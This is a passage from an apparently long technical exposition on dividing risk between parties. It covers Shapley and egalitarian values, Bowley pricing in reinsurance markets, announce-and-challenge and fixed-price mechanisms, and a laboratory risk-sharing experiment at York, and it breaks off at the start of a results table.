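The *egalitarian non-separable contribution value* gives each party the amount that the group would lose without it, plus an equal share of whatever remains. With the first set of worths, A's contribution is 17.71 and B's is 4.83, which leaves 2.04 to share, so A again receives 18.72 and B receives 5.85. The parties would end up with the same amounts if they reported truthfully under the pivotal mechanism and then received equal refunds of their payments. But the refunds would give them a reason to misreport, so the value does not provide a mechanism for reaching this division.

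For two parties, all three formulas give the same answer if they use the same coalition worths, so the difference between 5.49 and 5.85 for B comes entirely from what B is worth alone. Funaki and colleagues state that the refunded payments match the egalitarian value under either set of worths. That is true for three or more parties, but for two it is true only when a lone party can pick its best option.

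The formulas give different results in the three-party example from the previous section, where C has a risk tolerance of 40 and the best division is worth 35.30. The table includes a variant in which the middle parties can reject the prices but the last party cannot.

| Procedure | Value, and worth of a lone party | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price and choose with bidding | Centre of the imputation set, average | 12.94 | 5.90 | 16.46 |
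| Price, accept and choose with bidding | Shapley value, best option | 13.84 | 4.54 | 16.91 |
| The same in random order, but the last party cannot reject | Shapley value, average | 13.40 | 6.73 | 15.16 |
| Refunded pivotal payments | Egalitarian value, either | 13.87 | 7.56 | 13.87 |

B does worst when a single party can impose its best option, because B's favourite division on this menu is worth only 6.14 to B, while C's favourite is worth 24.57 to C. The refunded payments treat A and C alike because the group would lose 10.73 without A and 10.73 without C.

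### Is an equal split fair?

Ogaku calls a division fair if every party gains the same amount above its average over the menu. Bidding for the first move always produces such a division, but whether it is really fair depends on those averages.

Funaki and colleagues interpret a party's average as what it could expect if someone picked an option at random. That seems a reasonable neutral starting point, but a risk-averse party would value the random pick at less than the average of the options' certainty equivalents, because that average leaves out the risk over which option is picked. A random pick from the three divisions is worth 3.84 to B, whose average is 4.34, and 17.87 to A, whose average is 17.92.

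The menu is the more serious problem. Adding 0/100 raises B's payoff after bidding from 5.49 to 8.06, but only from 4.34 to 4.98 when A moves first without bidding. The extra option lowers A's average considerably, and the auction's result depends on both parties' averages. The auction removes the advantage of moving first but can increase the advantage of writing the menu.

The averages also don't account for what the parties own. This table compares the payoffs with those of two partners who each start with half of the venture.

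| Procedure | A's gain | B's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Price and choose, A moves first | 4.63 | −2.53 |
| Price and choose with bidding | 3.48 | −1.37 |
| Price, accept and choose with bidding | 3.12 | −1.02 |
| Price and choose with bidding, all percentages on the menu | 0.48 | 1.62 |
| Outside option with bidding | 1.05 | 1.05 |

In the second row, B gave up part of what it owned and ended worse off, and A received more than the whole gain from the agreement. It would therefore be odd to call this division fair just because both parties gained 1.15 above their averages.

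The last row combines two of Echenique and Núñez's remedies, which they treat separately. With an outside option, the first party keeps the whole gain of 2.10, so the parties bid 1.05 for the first move, and Ogaku's argument about bids applies unchanged. This division has a better claim to fairness if the partners accept their starting shares as legitimate. If they have just inherited the venture and have no shares yet, an average over a menu that both accept may be as good a benchmark as any.

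Adding further principles may still leave more than one possible rule. Green (2005), in *Compensatory Transfers in Two-Player Decision Problems*, derives a family of rules from three axioms. Each party may claim compensation for not getting another option. The claim equals how much more that option is worth to the party than the chosen one, minus t times the total value that the option would waste. The transfer is the average of the two parties' largest claims, counted with opposite signs.

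With no penalty, A can claim 1.32 for giving up the whole venture and B can claim 0.72 for giving up the equal split, so B pays A 0.30, which gives the same 18.72 and 5.85 as the Shapley value. With a penalty of 0.5, both claims disappear, and the parties take the 75/25 split without any payment. The penalty reduces the influence of wasteful options, but an option that adds a large side payment to the efficient split wastes nothing, so it would still support a large claim.

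*Multi-Utilitarianism in Two-Agent Quasilinear Social Choice* (Chambers, 2017) extends Green's family and finds that a wide class of rules satisfies efficiency and four other axioms. Funaki and colleagues therefore conclude that an arbitrator who picks one efficient mechanism over another also chooses a standard for dividing the gain. It would be more accurate to describe the auction's result as an equal gain above a stated benchmark, which the parties should be able to judge before they agree to use it.

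## Posted prices in reinsurance

In price and choose, the first party can set a separate price for every division on the menu. Sellers of insurance usually quote a single rate, and the customer decides how much cover to buy at that rate. Actuaries have studied this arrangement since the 1960s, mostly for reinsurance, in which an insurer passes part of its risk to another company.

A reinsurer posts a pricing rule, and the insurer buys whatever cover suits it best. The reinsurer can predict what the insurer would buy under each rule, so it posts the rule that works out best for itself. Economists call the outcome a *Bowley solution*, after A. L. Bowley's 1928 paper on a market with one buyer and one seller.

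Chan and Gerber (1985), in *The Reinsurer's Monopoly and the Bowley Solution*, let the reinsurer choose from a wide range of pricing rules. The reinsurer assigns a number P to every state, with an average of one, and charges E[PR] for a contract that pays R. A sure unit of money therefore costs 1, and cover costs more than its average payout if it pays out mainly in states where P is high.

### A small case with exponential utilities

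Suppose B is an insurer that is equally likely to owe 0 or 100, and A is a reinsurer with no other risks. Their risk tolerances are still 10 and 30. With only two states, the pricing rule is a single number q, the price of a contract that pays 1 if the loss occurs.

If B buys y units of cover, it is 100 − y poorer after a loss than without one. One more unit of cover costs B q if there is no loss and brings it 1 − q, net of the price, if there is. With exponential utility, B stops buying when

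exp((100 − y)/10) = q/(1 − q),

which gives y = 100 − 10 log(q/(1 − q)). At a price of 0.5, the average claim, B would insure the whole loss. At higher prices it keeps some of the risk.

A knows this formula and chooses q to maximise its own certainty equivalent,

qy − 30 log(½(1 + exp(y/30))).

The best price for A is 0.983, at which B buys 59.7 units. The table compares this result with two others. Gains are relative to having no reinsurance.

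| How the parties set the price | Cover | Premium | A's gain | B's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both take a market price of 0.924 as given | 75 | 69.31 | 12.74 | 4.90 |
| A posts a price per unit (Bowley solution) | 59.7 | 58.68 | 15.91 | 0.87 |
| A offers 75 units for a fixed premium, or nothing | 75 | 74.21 | 17.64 | 0 |

The Bowley solution wastes 0.86 of a possible gain of 17.64. At 59.7 units, one more unit is worth 0.98 to B and would cost A 0.88 to provide, so both would gain if A sold it for 0.95. But A has to charge the same price for every unit, and if it cut the price to 0.95, it would lose more on the first 59.7 units than it gained on the extra one. Both would prefer a contract for 75 units at a premium of 73 to the Bowley solution.

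In the last row, A can make a final offer for the whole contract and sells the efficient amount, so its power to set prices does not by itself cause the waste.

The waste can be larger when the reinsurer is risk neutral. An efficient division then gives the reinsurer all the risk, but Chan and Gerber found that an insurer with low risk aversion passes on only about half. Their approximate formulas imply that the reinsurer gets half of the possible gain, the insurer gets a quarter, and the remaining quarter is lost.

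They also considered a risk-averse reinsurer that already carries risks of its own. If the risks are small and the tolerances are those of A and B, B keeps four sevenths of its own risk and takes on one seventh of A's. An efficient division would give B a quarter of each, so each trade is four sevenths of the efficient size. Chan and Gerber got the same approximations when the insurer had quadratic utility, and conjectured that the form of the utility does not matter when risk aversion is small.

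### When the outcome is efficient but the insurer gains nothing

By contrast, Boonen and Ghossoub (2023) proved in *Bowley vs. Pareto Optima in Reinsurance Contracting* that, for insurers with other preferences, every Bowley solution is Pareto efficient and leaves the insurer exactly as well off as with no contract. Conversely, a reinsurer that posts a suitable pricing rule can bring about any Pareto efficient contract that leaves the insurer indifferent.

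The reinsurer's valuation only has to be cash invariant. The insurer's must be convex, meaning it favours diversification, and *comonotonic additive*, meaning the value of two risks that rise and fall together is the sum of their separate values. Average value at risk meets both conditions. Exponential utility is not comonotonic additive, so the theorem does not apply to B.

This property makes each unit of the same cover equally valuable to the insurer. Suppose an insurer owes 0 or 100 with equal chance and judges its risk by the average over the worst 60 per cent of outcomes. Five sixths of those outcomes are losses, so the insurer considers its risk as bad as a sure cost of 83.3, and every unit of cover is worth 0.833 to it. A risk-neutral reinsurer can charge that price for all 100 units and keep the whole gain of 33.3. But B values the first unit at almost 1.00 and the 75th at 0.92,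 so a reinsurer cannot take the whole gain from B with a single price.

The general proof uses the same idea. If the insurer gained from the contract, the reinsurer could raise the price to what the cover is worth to the insurer, who would still buy it. The reinsurer therefore collects the whole gain, so it wants to sell the cover that makes that gain largest.

A weak point of the Bowley solution, as Boonen and Ghossoub define it, is the assumption that an indifferent insurer buys whatever the reinsurer would most like to sell. If A were the reinsurer in the last example, it would want to sell only 48.3 units at 0.833, for a gain of 7.28. A slight discount would not secure this sale, because the insurer would then buy all 100 units and A would gain only 3.08. With more possible sizes of loss, the reinsurer can often avoid the problem by discounting only the cover it wants to sell.

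Boonen and Ghossoub treat their result as a warning. An insurer that gains nothing has no reason to buy, so they call such contracts not marketable. For a common class of these preferences, the ordinary competitive equilibrium instead leaves the reinsurer with no gain. They suggest Nash bargaining as one way for both sides to gain.

### One loading for all risks

Many insurers use a simpler pricing rule than the one Boonen and Ghossoub allow. They charge the average claim plus a fixed percentage, called a *loading*. If a reinsurer must apply the same loading to every kind of cover, the resulting division of risk can be inefficient even when the insurer's valuation is comonotonic additive.

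Suppose an insurer has a 60 per cent chance of losing nothing, a 30 per cent chance of losing 20 and a 10 per cent chance of losing 100. It measures its risk as the average loss over the worst 20 per cent of outcomes. A risk-neutral reinsurer can cover the first 20 of any loss, the next 80, or both.

| Cover | Average claim | Worth to the insurer | Highest loading the insurer will pay |
|---|---|---|---|
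| First 20 of the loss | 8 | 20 | 150% |
| Next 80 of the loss | 8 | 40 | 400% |

With separate prices, the reinsurer charges a total of 60 for both parts and gains 44. With a single loading, it can sell both at 150 per cent and gain 24, or sell only the upper part at 400 per cent and gain 32. It chooses 400 per cent, so the insurer bears the first 20 of every loss. The reinsurer could carry that risk more cheaply, so a possible gain of 12 is lost.

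In *Bowley Insurance with Expected Utility Maximization of the Policyholders*, Boonen and Jiang (2023) studied a risk-neutral insurer that sets the loading and a risk-averse policyholder who maximizes expected utility and may suffer one fixed loss. They proved that if a higher loading always reduces the cover the policyholder buys, some contract other than the one the two sides reach would leave one of them better off and neither worse off.

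In their example, the policyholder has exponential utility with a risk tolerance of 500 and a 40 per cent chance of losing 1,000. Their formulas give a loading of about 59 per cent, at which the policyholder insures just over half of the loss. The insurer expects a profit of about 122, the policyholder gains 54, and the remaining 58 of the possible gain is lost. These shares are close to the half, quarter and quarter from Chan and Gerber's approximation, although this risk is not small.

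The condition on demand holds for exponential, quadratic and logarithmic utility, but not for every risk-averse policyholder. Boonen and Jiang give the example of someone with utility −1/x and wealth of 710 who could lose 700. Over some range of prices, this person buys more cover as the price rises, probably because a higher premium leaves them poorer and so more afraid of the loss.

Reinsurers can also buy reinsurance, which creates a chain of contracts. Lemaire and Quairiere (1986) describe Gerber's model of these chains, in which every company has exponential utility, sells only proportional cover and charges a loading on the average claim. The resulting contracts are not Pareto efficient either.

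Restricting prices does not always make the outcome worse. Boonen, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto and Bowley Reinsurance Games in Peer-to-Peer Insurance*, studied a pool whose members share losses among themselves and pass some on to a reinsurer. All parties care only about the mean and variance of their costs. In this setting, the Bowley solution is never Pareto efficient, even if the reinsurer can set a different loading for each member.

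In the numerical examples, charging every member the same loading mainly helped those with the riskiest losses, who would otherwise have paid more. When the reinsurer was not very risk averse, the single loading also produced a larger total gain than separate loadings. A rule that limits what a monopolist can charge may therefore offset some of the waste its market power causes.

### Competing reinsurers

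An insurer with several offers can refuse a high price without giving up its cover. In *Subgame Perfect Nash Equilibria in Large Reinsurance Markets*, Andraos, Ghossoub and Zhu (2025) studied a market with any number of insurers and reinsurers. Each reinsurer posts prices, which may vary by insurer and by layer of loss. Each insurer then buys cover for each layer from any reinsurer it chooses, or keeps that layer itself. The valuations are comonotonic additive, as in Boonen and Ghossoub's theorem.

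Each reinsurer has a cost of bearing a given layer, and the insurer has a cost of keeping it. Andraos and colleagues proved that the parties are in a subgame-perfect equilibrium when the lowest posted price equals the second-lowest of these costs. The reinsurer with the lowest cost sells the layer and keeps the difference between the price and its cost. It cannot charge more, because a rival offers the same price, and charging less would only reduce its income.

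Suppose a second risk-neutral reinsurer, with expenses equal to 25 per cent of claims, offers cover to the insurer that could lose 20 or 100. Each layer would cost the first reinsurer 8 and the second 10, so the price of each layer falls to 10, the second-lowest cost. The insurer pays 20 for full cover instead of 60 and gains 40, while the first reinsurer gains 4. With only one reinsurer, the second-lowest cost is the insurer's own, so the insurer gains nothing.

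Andraos and colleagues prove that these equilibria exist and are efficient if the reinsurers are all risk neutral, even if they disagree about the probabilities, or if the insurers' losses all rise and fall together, as they might in a single large hurricane. Otherwise, the cost of one contract to a reinsurer can depend on which others it has sold, and the argument that treats each layer separately no longer works.

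The result also assumes that an insurer facing equal prices buys from the reinsurer with the lower cost. It does not rule out other equilibria, so it is weaker than the full implementation result for price and choose.

In a numerical example, three insurers face losses with the same distribution but give different weights to the worst outcomes. The second reinsurer has lower expenses than the first but expects larger losses.

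| Party | Gain with one reinsurer | Gain with two reinsurers |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer 1 | 0 | 0.555 |
| Insurer 2 | 0 | 0.784 |
| Insurer 3 | 0 | 1.320 |
| Reinsurer 1 | 2.933 | 0.273 |
| Reinsurer 2 | not in the market | 0.001 |

The total gain hardly changes, because the monopoly was already efficient. But about nine tenths of it now goes to the insurers. Although the second reinsurer earns almost nothing, the insurers' option to buy from it keeps the first reinsurer's prices down.

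This theorem does not cover exponential utility, but competition limits premiums in that case too. Boonen, Tan and Zhuang consider one insurer and several reinsurers that may have exponential utilities in *Optimal reinsurance with multiple reinsurers* (2021). They require contracts to be Pareto efficient and to satisfy a competition constraint they call coalition stability.

Suppose C, whose tolerance is 40, also offers to reinsure B, and the division must leave no smaller group able to do better by itself. The three could gain 28.37 together. B and C could gain 21.38 without A, so A can keep at most the remaining 6.99. A and B could gain 17.64 without C, so C can keep at most 10.73. B must therefore get at least 10.65, compared with 0.87 when A was the only seller.

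Policyholders can also avoid a monopolist by sharing risk among themselves. Ghossoub and colleagues compared the two arrangements using data on flood losses in the United States and found that the average gain was lower in a pool than in a market with a central insurer.

### When the reinsurer does not know the insurer's preferences

Most of this theory assumes that the reinsurer knows exactly how much the insurer dislikes risk. A reinsurer that does not know this may have to leave the insurer some of the gain. Suppose again that an insurer owes 0 or 100 with equal chance. A cautious insurer values full cover at its average loss over the worst 60 per cent of outcomes, which is 83.3. A less cautious one averages over the worst 80 per cent and values it at 62.5. The cover costs a risk-neutral reinsurer 50, but the reinsurer cannot tell which kind of insurer it faces.

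| Price of full cover | Who buys | Reinsurer's gain from a sale | Cautious insurer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 83.3 | Only the cautious insurer | 33.3 | 0 |
| 62.5 | Either | 12.5 | 20.8 |

The reinsurer does better with the high price if it thinks the insurer is more than 37.5 per cent likely to be cautious. A less cautious insurer then buys nothing, and a possible gain of 12.5 is lost. If the reinsurer thinks the probability is lower, it charges 62.5. Either type of insurer then buys full cover, which is efficient, and a cautious one keeps a gain of 20.8. The reinsurer's ignorance of the insurer's type can therefore help a cautious insurer, but it can also prevent a worthwhile contract.

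Boonen and Ghossoub likewise note that both sides can strictly gain from a Bowley solution when the reinsurer does not know the insurer's preferences. Boonen and Zhang (2021), in *Bowley Reinsurance with Asymmetric Information*, derive such solutions for a reinsurer that can use a very general premium formula. They allow only comonotone contracts, so that neither side profits from a larger loss.

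## Posted prices and reports compared

Price and choose requires parties who know each other's utilities, while Groves payments require each party to know only its own. But the two approaches overlap more than this suggests. A reporting mechanism can also make use of shared knowledge, and posted prices can work when some utilities are private. (The figures for A and B are again illustrative.)

### Announcements and challenges

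Suppose A and B want to share the venture in proportion to their risk tolerances, without any payment. B's tolerance is either 10 or 30. Both parties know which, but the court that enforces their contract does not. If the contract based the shares on B's report alone, B would again claim 30 when the true tolerance was 10.

Moore and Repullo (1988), in *Subgame Perfect Implementation*, let another party challenge such claims. Applied to this case, their mechanism has three stages:

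1. B announces a tolerance of 10 or 30.
2. A either accepts the announcement, and they share accordingly, or challenges it.
3. After a challenge, B pays a fine of 20 and chooses between half of the venture and a quarter of it plus a sure 2 from A.

The third stage tests the announcement by having B choose between half of the venture and the quarter plus 2. With a tolerance of 10, B values the half at 6.86 and the quarter plus 2 at 8.14, so B takes the quarter. With a tolerance of 30, the values are 15.60 and 11.97, so B takes the half. If B's choice contradicts the announcement, A receives the fine. If it confirms the announcement, A must also pay 20, and neither party receives either fine.

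If B falsely claims 30, A does best to challenge, because A then ends with 36.43 instead of 15.60. The challenge would leave B with −11.86, compared with 6.14 for telling the truth. If B's claim is true, a challenge would only cost A money. B therefore tells the truth in the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, and nobody pays a fine.

A second round can test A's utility in the same way. Moore and Repullo showed that if utilities are cash-invariant and bounded, mechanisms of this kind can implement any rule that assigns one outcome to each combination of utilities. If there are more than two parties, it is enough for each party's utility to be known to one other party.

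This makes announcements and challenges more flexible than price and choose, in which the menu and the order of moves determine who gets the gain. A and B could write an equal division of the gain into their rule, but they would have to agree beforehand on an outcome for every pair of utilities they might have.

Moore and Repullo also applied their approach to risk sharing. Two partners can see how a project turned out for each of them, but a court cannot. The efficient contract requires a payment that depends on both results. If each partner becomes less risk averse as it gets richer, its choice between two random payments can reveal how well it did.

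### Agreeing on one of several outcomes

A rule may allow several outcomes. For example, A and B might accept the 75/25 split with any payment between 0.72 and 2.82. In Moore and Repullo's general mechanism for two parties, both then simultaneously name an acceptable outcome. If they name different ones, the mechanism imposes an outcome that is bad for both.

A and B could therefore fail to coordinate. If each tossed a coin to choose between naming a payment of 1 and 2, they would get the bad outcome half the time. Moore and Repullo acknowledged in a footnote that random announcements can be an equilibrium. They suggested first drawing a rule that names a single outcome, which they thought would partly solve the problem.

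Ogaku points out that price and choose avoids this difficulty because the last party picks an option alone and nobody has to match anyone else's announcement.

### Small doubts about what others know

Like price and choose, the challenge mechanism assumes complete information, which here means that B's tolerance is *common knowledge*. In *Subgame-Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations*, Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues (2012) asked what happens if each party instead has a signal that is almost always right.

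In one example, a good is worth either 14 or 10 to a buyer, and the aim is for the buyer to pay its true value. If the buyer announces 10, the seller may challenge. The buyer then pays a fine of 9 and chooses between buying the good for 6 and taking a 50% chance of getting it for free. If the good's value is common knowledge between them, the buyer tells the truth.

Now suppose the buyer's signal is more reliable than the seller's. If the buyer always told the truth, a seller with a high signal who heard the buyer announce 10 would conclude that their own signal was wrong and would not challenge. The buyer could then announce 10 for a good that is probably worth 14 and save 4. Truth-telling is therefore not an equilibrium, however small the doubts are. Equilibria in which the parties randomise do not come close to truth-telling either.

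A different pattern of signals produces an equilibrium in which the buyer always announces 10 and the seller never challenges. If the seller did challenge, the buyer would conclude that the seller had a low signal and that the good is worth only 10. The buyer would then refuse to buy it for 6, and the seller would have to pay the fine. Under common knowledge, a challenge could not change the buyer's opinion of the good.

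Aghion and colleagues proved a general version of this second result for rules that are not *Maskin monotonic*. A rule is Maskin monotonic if it keeps selecting an outcome whenever preferences change without lowering that outcome in anyone's ranking. The buyer's rule is not Maskin monotonic because it selects a sale at 10 when the good is worth 10 but a sale at 14 when the good is worth 14, even though the higher value only makes a sale at 10 more attractive to the buyer. For any mechanism with finitely many strategies that implements a non-monotonic rule, some arbitrarily small doubts create an equilibrium with a wrong outcome.

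*Robustness of subgame perfect implementation* (2016), a Bank of England working paper, replies that people typically know their own preferences better than anyone else does, and therefore considers a narrower class of doubts. This reasonably answers the general theorem, but the first failure above occurs precisely when the buyer is better informed. Aghion, Fehr and colleagues also found more lying in the laboratory when they introduced small doubts (*The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation*).

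### Whether price and choose is fragile too

Echenique and Núñez show that the rule behind price and choose is not Maskin monotonic either. In their example, both parties value three options at 1, 0 and −1. The second party picks the first option and pays 1. Suppose that the second party's value for the middle option now falls from 0 to −2. The original outcome has not fallen in anyone's ranking, so a Maskin monotonic rule would still select it. But the second party's average value has fallen, and by the formula for indifference prices it must now pay 5/3. (The paper gives the new price as 2/3, apparently a slip, but either figure violates the condition.)

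The 2012 theorem does not strictly apply, because it covers only finite or countable sets of strategies and a price can be any real number. This exception matters little in practice, since people pay in whole cents. Echenique and Núñez leave open whether their mechanism has the same problem.

With two parties there is a stronger defence, which follows from the earlier proof but is not a published theorem. B moves last, so it needs to know only its own utility. Suppose it does, and A is almost certain what B's utility is. By tilting the indifference prices slightly, A can get very close to 20.23 if its belief is right. If B picked any other division, A would get at most 18.13 in that case, and any gain when its belief is wrong would be too unlikely to make up for the loss. The chance of an inefficient choice therefore approaches zero as A approaches certainty.

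The argument fails if B learns about its own valuation from A's prices. For example, B might infer from a surprisingly generous offer for taking a larger share that A knows something bad about the venture. The argument also does not cover three or more parties, because prices posted early may change what a middle party believes about the parties after it.

### Careless and hostile choosers

Echenique and Núñez also relax the assumption that B always picks its best option. Suppose B picks the option that is worst for A among those that leave B within 0.20 of its best result. At the indifference prices, B would pick 100/0, and A would get 15.41 instead of 20.23.

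A can protect itself by lowering the price of 75/25 by 0.20 and raising the other two prices by 0.10 each. B is then 0.30 better off with 75/25 than with either alternative, so even a careless and hostile B picks it. A ends with 20.03.

Echenique and Núñez prove that the efficient option is the only equilibrium outcome if the permitted error is small enough, even if A makes errors of the same size. On this menu, their condition allows errors of up to about 0.79. A chooser who resented getting 4.34 out of 24.57 might give up more than 0.79 to punish A, and the theorem does not cover that case.

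### When one party's utility is private

Greater uncertainty does more harm. Suppose only B knows its own tolerance, and A thinks it is 10 with probability 0.1 and 30 with probability 0.9. If A posts prices for the same three divisions, its best prices are those that would make a B with a tolerance of 30 indifferent.

| Division (A's share first) | Price B pays A | B ends with if its tolerance is 30 | B ends with if its tolerance is 10 | A ends with |
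|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 7.08 | 8.52 | −0.22 | 22.68 |
| 75/25 | 1.44 | 8.52 | 4.70 | 19.87 |
| 100/0 | −8.52 | 8.52 | 8.52 | 11.22 |

If B's tolerance is 30, it picks the equal split, which is efficient because A's tolerance is also 30. But if B's tolerance is 10, it prefers to give up the venture and collect 8.52, which leaves the pair with a total of 19.74 instead of 24.57. B gains from A's mistake, since it would have got only 4.34 if A had known B's tolerance.

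A could avoid this waste by posting prices of about 5.81, 0.17 and −5.97, adjusted very slightly to break ties. B would then pick the efficient division whichever tolerance it had. Compared with the first prices, A would gain 7.38 if B's tolerance were 10 and lose 1.28 if it were 30. Allowing for A's own aversion to risk, the change is worthwhile only if A thinks a tolerance of 10 is more than about 12 per cent likely, so it is not worthwhile at odds of nine to one against a tolerance of 10. A party that posts prices may therefore accept a bad outcome with an unlikely type of partner to charge the likely type more.

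The division is efficient again if B posts the prices instead and everyone knows that A's tolerance is 30. B then sets the prices that make A indifferent.

| Division (A's share first) | Price A pays B | A ends with | B ends with if its tolerance is 10 | B ends with if its tolerance is 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | −2.32 | 17.92 | 4.54 | 13.28 |
| 75/25 | 0.50 | 17.92 | 6.65 | 10.47 |
| 100/0 | 1.82 | 17.92 | 1.82 | 1.82 |

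B now wants A to pick the efficient division in each case, which is 75/25 if B's tolerance is 10 and 50/50 if it is 30. A doesn't need to know B's tolerance, because A only compares its own results. At exactly these prices, however, A can't tell which division B wants. B could make one option slightly cheaper, or the rules could let B name the option A should pick if A is indifferent.

Posting prices and reporting a utility are equivalent here. In both cases, B ends with the pair's total value minus 17.92, which is the payoff a Groves payment would give B for reporting truthfully. B cannot influence the 17.92. The budget balances because A has nothing to report, so A can pay or receive B's payment without affecting anyone's incentives.

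If only one party's utility is hard to observe, that party should therefore post the prices. But this does not ensure that both parties will take part. For example, if each already owned half of the venture, a B with a tolerance of 30 would have 15.60 and would refuse an arrangement that gave it 13.28.

### When both utilities are private

If neither party knows the other's utility, neither can work out the indifference prices. Groves payments still make truthful reporting a dominant strategy, but they generally do not sum to zero. With a price fixed in advance, one party pays exactly what the other receives, and neither can manipulate the price.

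In 1987 Hagerty and Rogerson studied the sale of a single object, as Myerson and Satterthwaite had earlier. According to *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* (2026), they proved that fixed prices, including prices drawn at random, are the only mechanisms in which reporting truthfully is a dominant strategy, neither party loses by taking part, and the seller receives exactly what the buyer pays.

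Dobzinski and Shaulker (2026), in *Welfare Maximization in Bilateral Trade*, give a short argument that a non-random price must be independent of both parties' reports. As with Groves payments, a party's own report cannot change what it pays or receives in a sale. The buyer pays exactly what the seller receives, so neither report can change the price. Fixed prices can still be optimal if the rules require only that no outside money enters, according to *Improved Approximation Ratios of Fixed-Price Mechanisms in Bilateral Trades* (2023).

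A fixed price misses some worthwhile trades. Suppose the buyer's and seller's values are independent and equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. At a price of one half, they trade a quarter of the time and achieve 75 per cent of the possible gains from trade. Researchers often measure *welfare* instead, which is the object's average value to whoever ends up with it. The fixed price achieves 94 per cent of the maximum welfare. This share is higher because welfare also includes the seller's initial value for the object.

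Lin, Dong and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Exact Welfare Guarantee of Fixed-Price Bilateral Trade* that, for any independent distributions of the two values, some fixed price achieves more than 73.8 per cent of the maximum welfare, and that no higher percentage can be guaranteed. A computer has checked their proof. Earlier work had placed the figure between 72.9 and 73.8 per cent.

In the hardest cases, the buyer almost always has an ordinary value but has a tiny chance of an enormous one, and the seller's possible values spread over the same range as the buyer's ordinary ones. Many sellers would then refuse a low price, and a buyer with an ordinary value would refuse a high one.

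The guarantee is weaker for gains from trade. Lin and colleagues calculate that if the possible gains equal the seller's initial welfare, the best fixed price secures at least 54 per cent of them. The figure falls to 36 per cent if the gains are a tenth of that welfare and to 26 per cent if they are a hundredth, and it approaches zero as the gains shrink further.

Dobzinski and Shaulker get a slightly better result by requiring a dominant strategy only for the seller. The buyer makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer at or above a reserve price. The seller does best to accept any offer above the object's value to the seller, but the buyer must guess what the seller will accept. With a suitable reserve price, the mechanism always achieves at least 74.6 per cent of the maximum welfare.

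Without a reserve price, the guarantee falls to about 63 per cent because the buyer offers too little. Like A in the example above, the buyer risks an inefficient outcome to get better terms from the more likely type of partner. If the seller makes the offer, no positive percentage can be guaranteed. No deterministic mechanism can guarantee more than 89 per cent, even if truthful reporting only has to be best on average.

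### From one object to a shared risk

These results apply to risk most directly when the parties can trade only a fixed block of it. Suppose A and B each own half of the venture, and A may buy a quarter of it from B. The block is worth 2.82 to A and 0.72 to B, measured by how much it changes each party's certainty equivalent.

If utilities are cash invariant, the argument for a fixed price applies unchanged. The percentage guarantees also apply if the parties' tolerances are independent, but they cover only the average value of the block, not the rest of the venture or any dislike of not knowing whether a trade will take place.

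A fixed price is sometimes enough for full efficiency. Suppose each party's tolerance is either 10 or 30, and each says whether it wants to buy or sell a quarter of the venture for 1.77. A party with a tolerance of 30 should offer to buy, and a party with a tolerance of 10 should offer to sell, whatever the other does. They then trade only if their tolerances differ, which is exactly when trade is efficient. The expected-externality mechanism led to the same payment of 1.77, so in this case it is equivalent to a posted price.

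When more tolerances are possible, a fixed block cannot always be the right size. If A's tolerance is 20 and B's is 10, the efficient division gives A two thirds of the venture. The extra quarter is worth only 1.11 to A, so A refuses to pay 1.77 for it, and the pair loses a possible gain of 0.59. At a price of 1 they would trade, but they would gain only 0.39 of the possible 0.59.

Risk is divisible, and either party may be the one who should take more. Hagerty and Rogerson's theorem concerns a single object, so it does not show that fixed prices are the only robust way to share risk. For the same reason, the worst-case percentages cannot be used to estimate, in general, how much of the gain from sharing risk a fixed price would achieve.

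### The mechanisms side by side

The table assumes cash-invariant utilities and the basic version of each mechanism. The fixed price applies to one block of risk, as in the examples above.

| | Groves payments (pivotal form) | Expected-externality payments | Announce and challenge | Price and choose | Fixed price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What each party must know | Its own utility | Its own utility and the probabilities of the others' | The utilities it may have to challenge, and its own | Its own utility and those of the parties after it | Its own utility |
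| Is the truth best? | Yes, whatever the others report | On average, if the others are truthful | In equilibrium, but small doubts can upset this | Nobody reports a utility | Yes, whatever the other party answers |
| Does the budget balance? | No, money can leave the group | Yes | Yes, unless one of two parties makes a false challenge | Yes, even after mistakes | Yes |
| Will everyone take part? | Not always, if they already own shares | Not always | Depends on the rule they implement | Not always, unless they add an outside option | Yes |
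| Is the outcome unique? | Other equilibria are possible | Other equilibria are possible | Yes, if the rule names one outcome | Every equilibrium is efficient, with the same payoffs | Other equilibria are possible |
| Who gets the gain? | Each party pays for its effect on the others, which can use up most of the gain | Depends on the assumed probabilities | Whoever the rule specifies | The first party gets everything above the averages | Depends on the price, and some of the gain may be lost |

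## Evidence from laboratories and villages

The theory describes how people would divide a risk efficiently and predicts how they would behave under particular rules. Researchers have used experiments and surveys of farming villages to test whether people share risk efficiently. Nearly all the evidence on how they behave under particular rules comes from laboratories.

### Pairs dividing a lottery

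In 1997 three economists at the University of York asked 23 pairs of people to choose among risky prospects and agree on how to divide the proceeds. All but one pair split every prospect equally, although partners with different risk tolerances could have done better. *A Simple Risk-Sharing Experiment* (Bone, Hey and Suckling, 2000) describes a second experiment designed to find out why.

The 120 participants were students at York, many of them studying economics. Each first divided £20 between green and red, and would later draw a ball from a bag with two green balls and one red. Someone who put £16 on green would get £16 if the ball was green and £4 if it was red. Putting £10 on each colour guaranteed £10. Moving money from red to green, starting from that even split, raised both the average payoff and the risk.

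The computer then paired participants who had mostly made different choices and gave each pair a joint lottery. Without telling them, it set each prize to the sum of what the partners had chosen for themselves. Suppose one partner had put £16 on green and the other £12. Their joint lottery would pay £28 on green and £12 on red, and they could divide it in these two ways, among others.

| Division | First partner (green/red) | Second partner (green/red) |
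|---|---|---|
| Equal split | £14 / £6 | £14 / £6 |
| Each partner's own earlier choice | £16 / £4 | £12 / £8 |

Both partners should prefer the second row, because each could have chosen £14 and £6 in the first stage and did not. The second row also meets Borch's condition, apart from rounding to whole pounds. Each partner stopped moving money to green when another pound there was worth as much as a pound on red, so both would trade pounds between the two colours at the same rate.

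Bone and colleagues ran three versions of the second stage. In the first, a pair chose between the two rows. In the second, the partners could agree on any division by exchanging proposals and short messages, and got the equal split if they failed to agree. The third version was the same, except that the pair could take a sure £20 instead of the lottery and divide that.

| What the pairs agreed | Choice of two divisions | Any division | Any division, or a sure £20 |
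|---|---|---|---|
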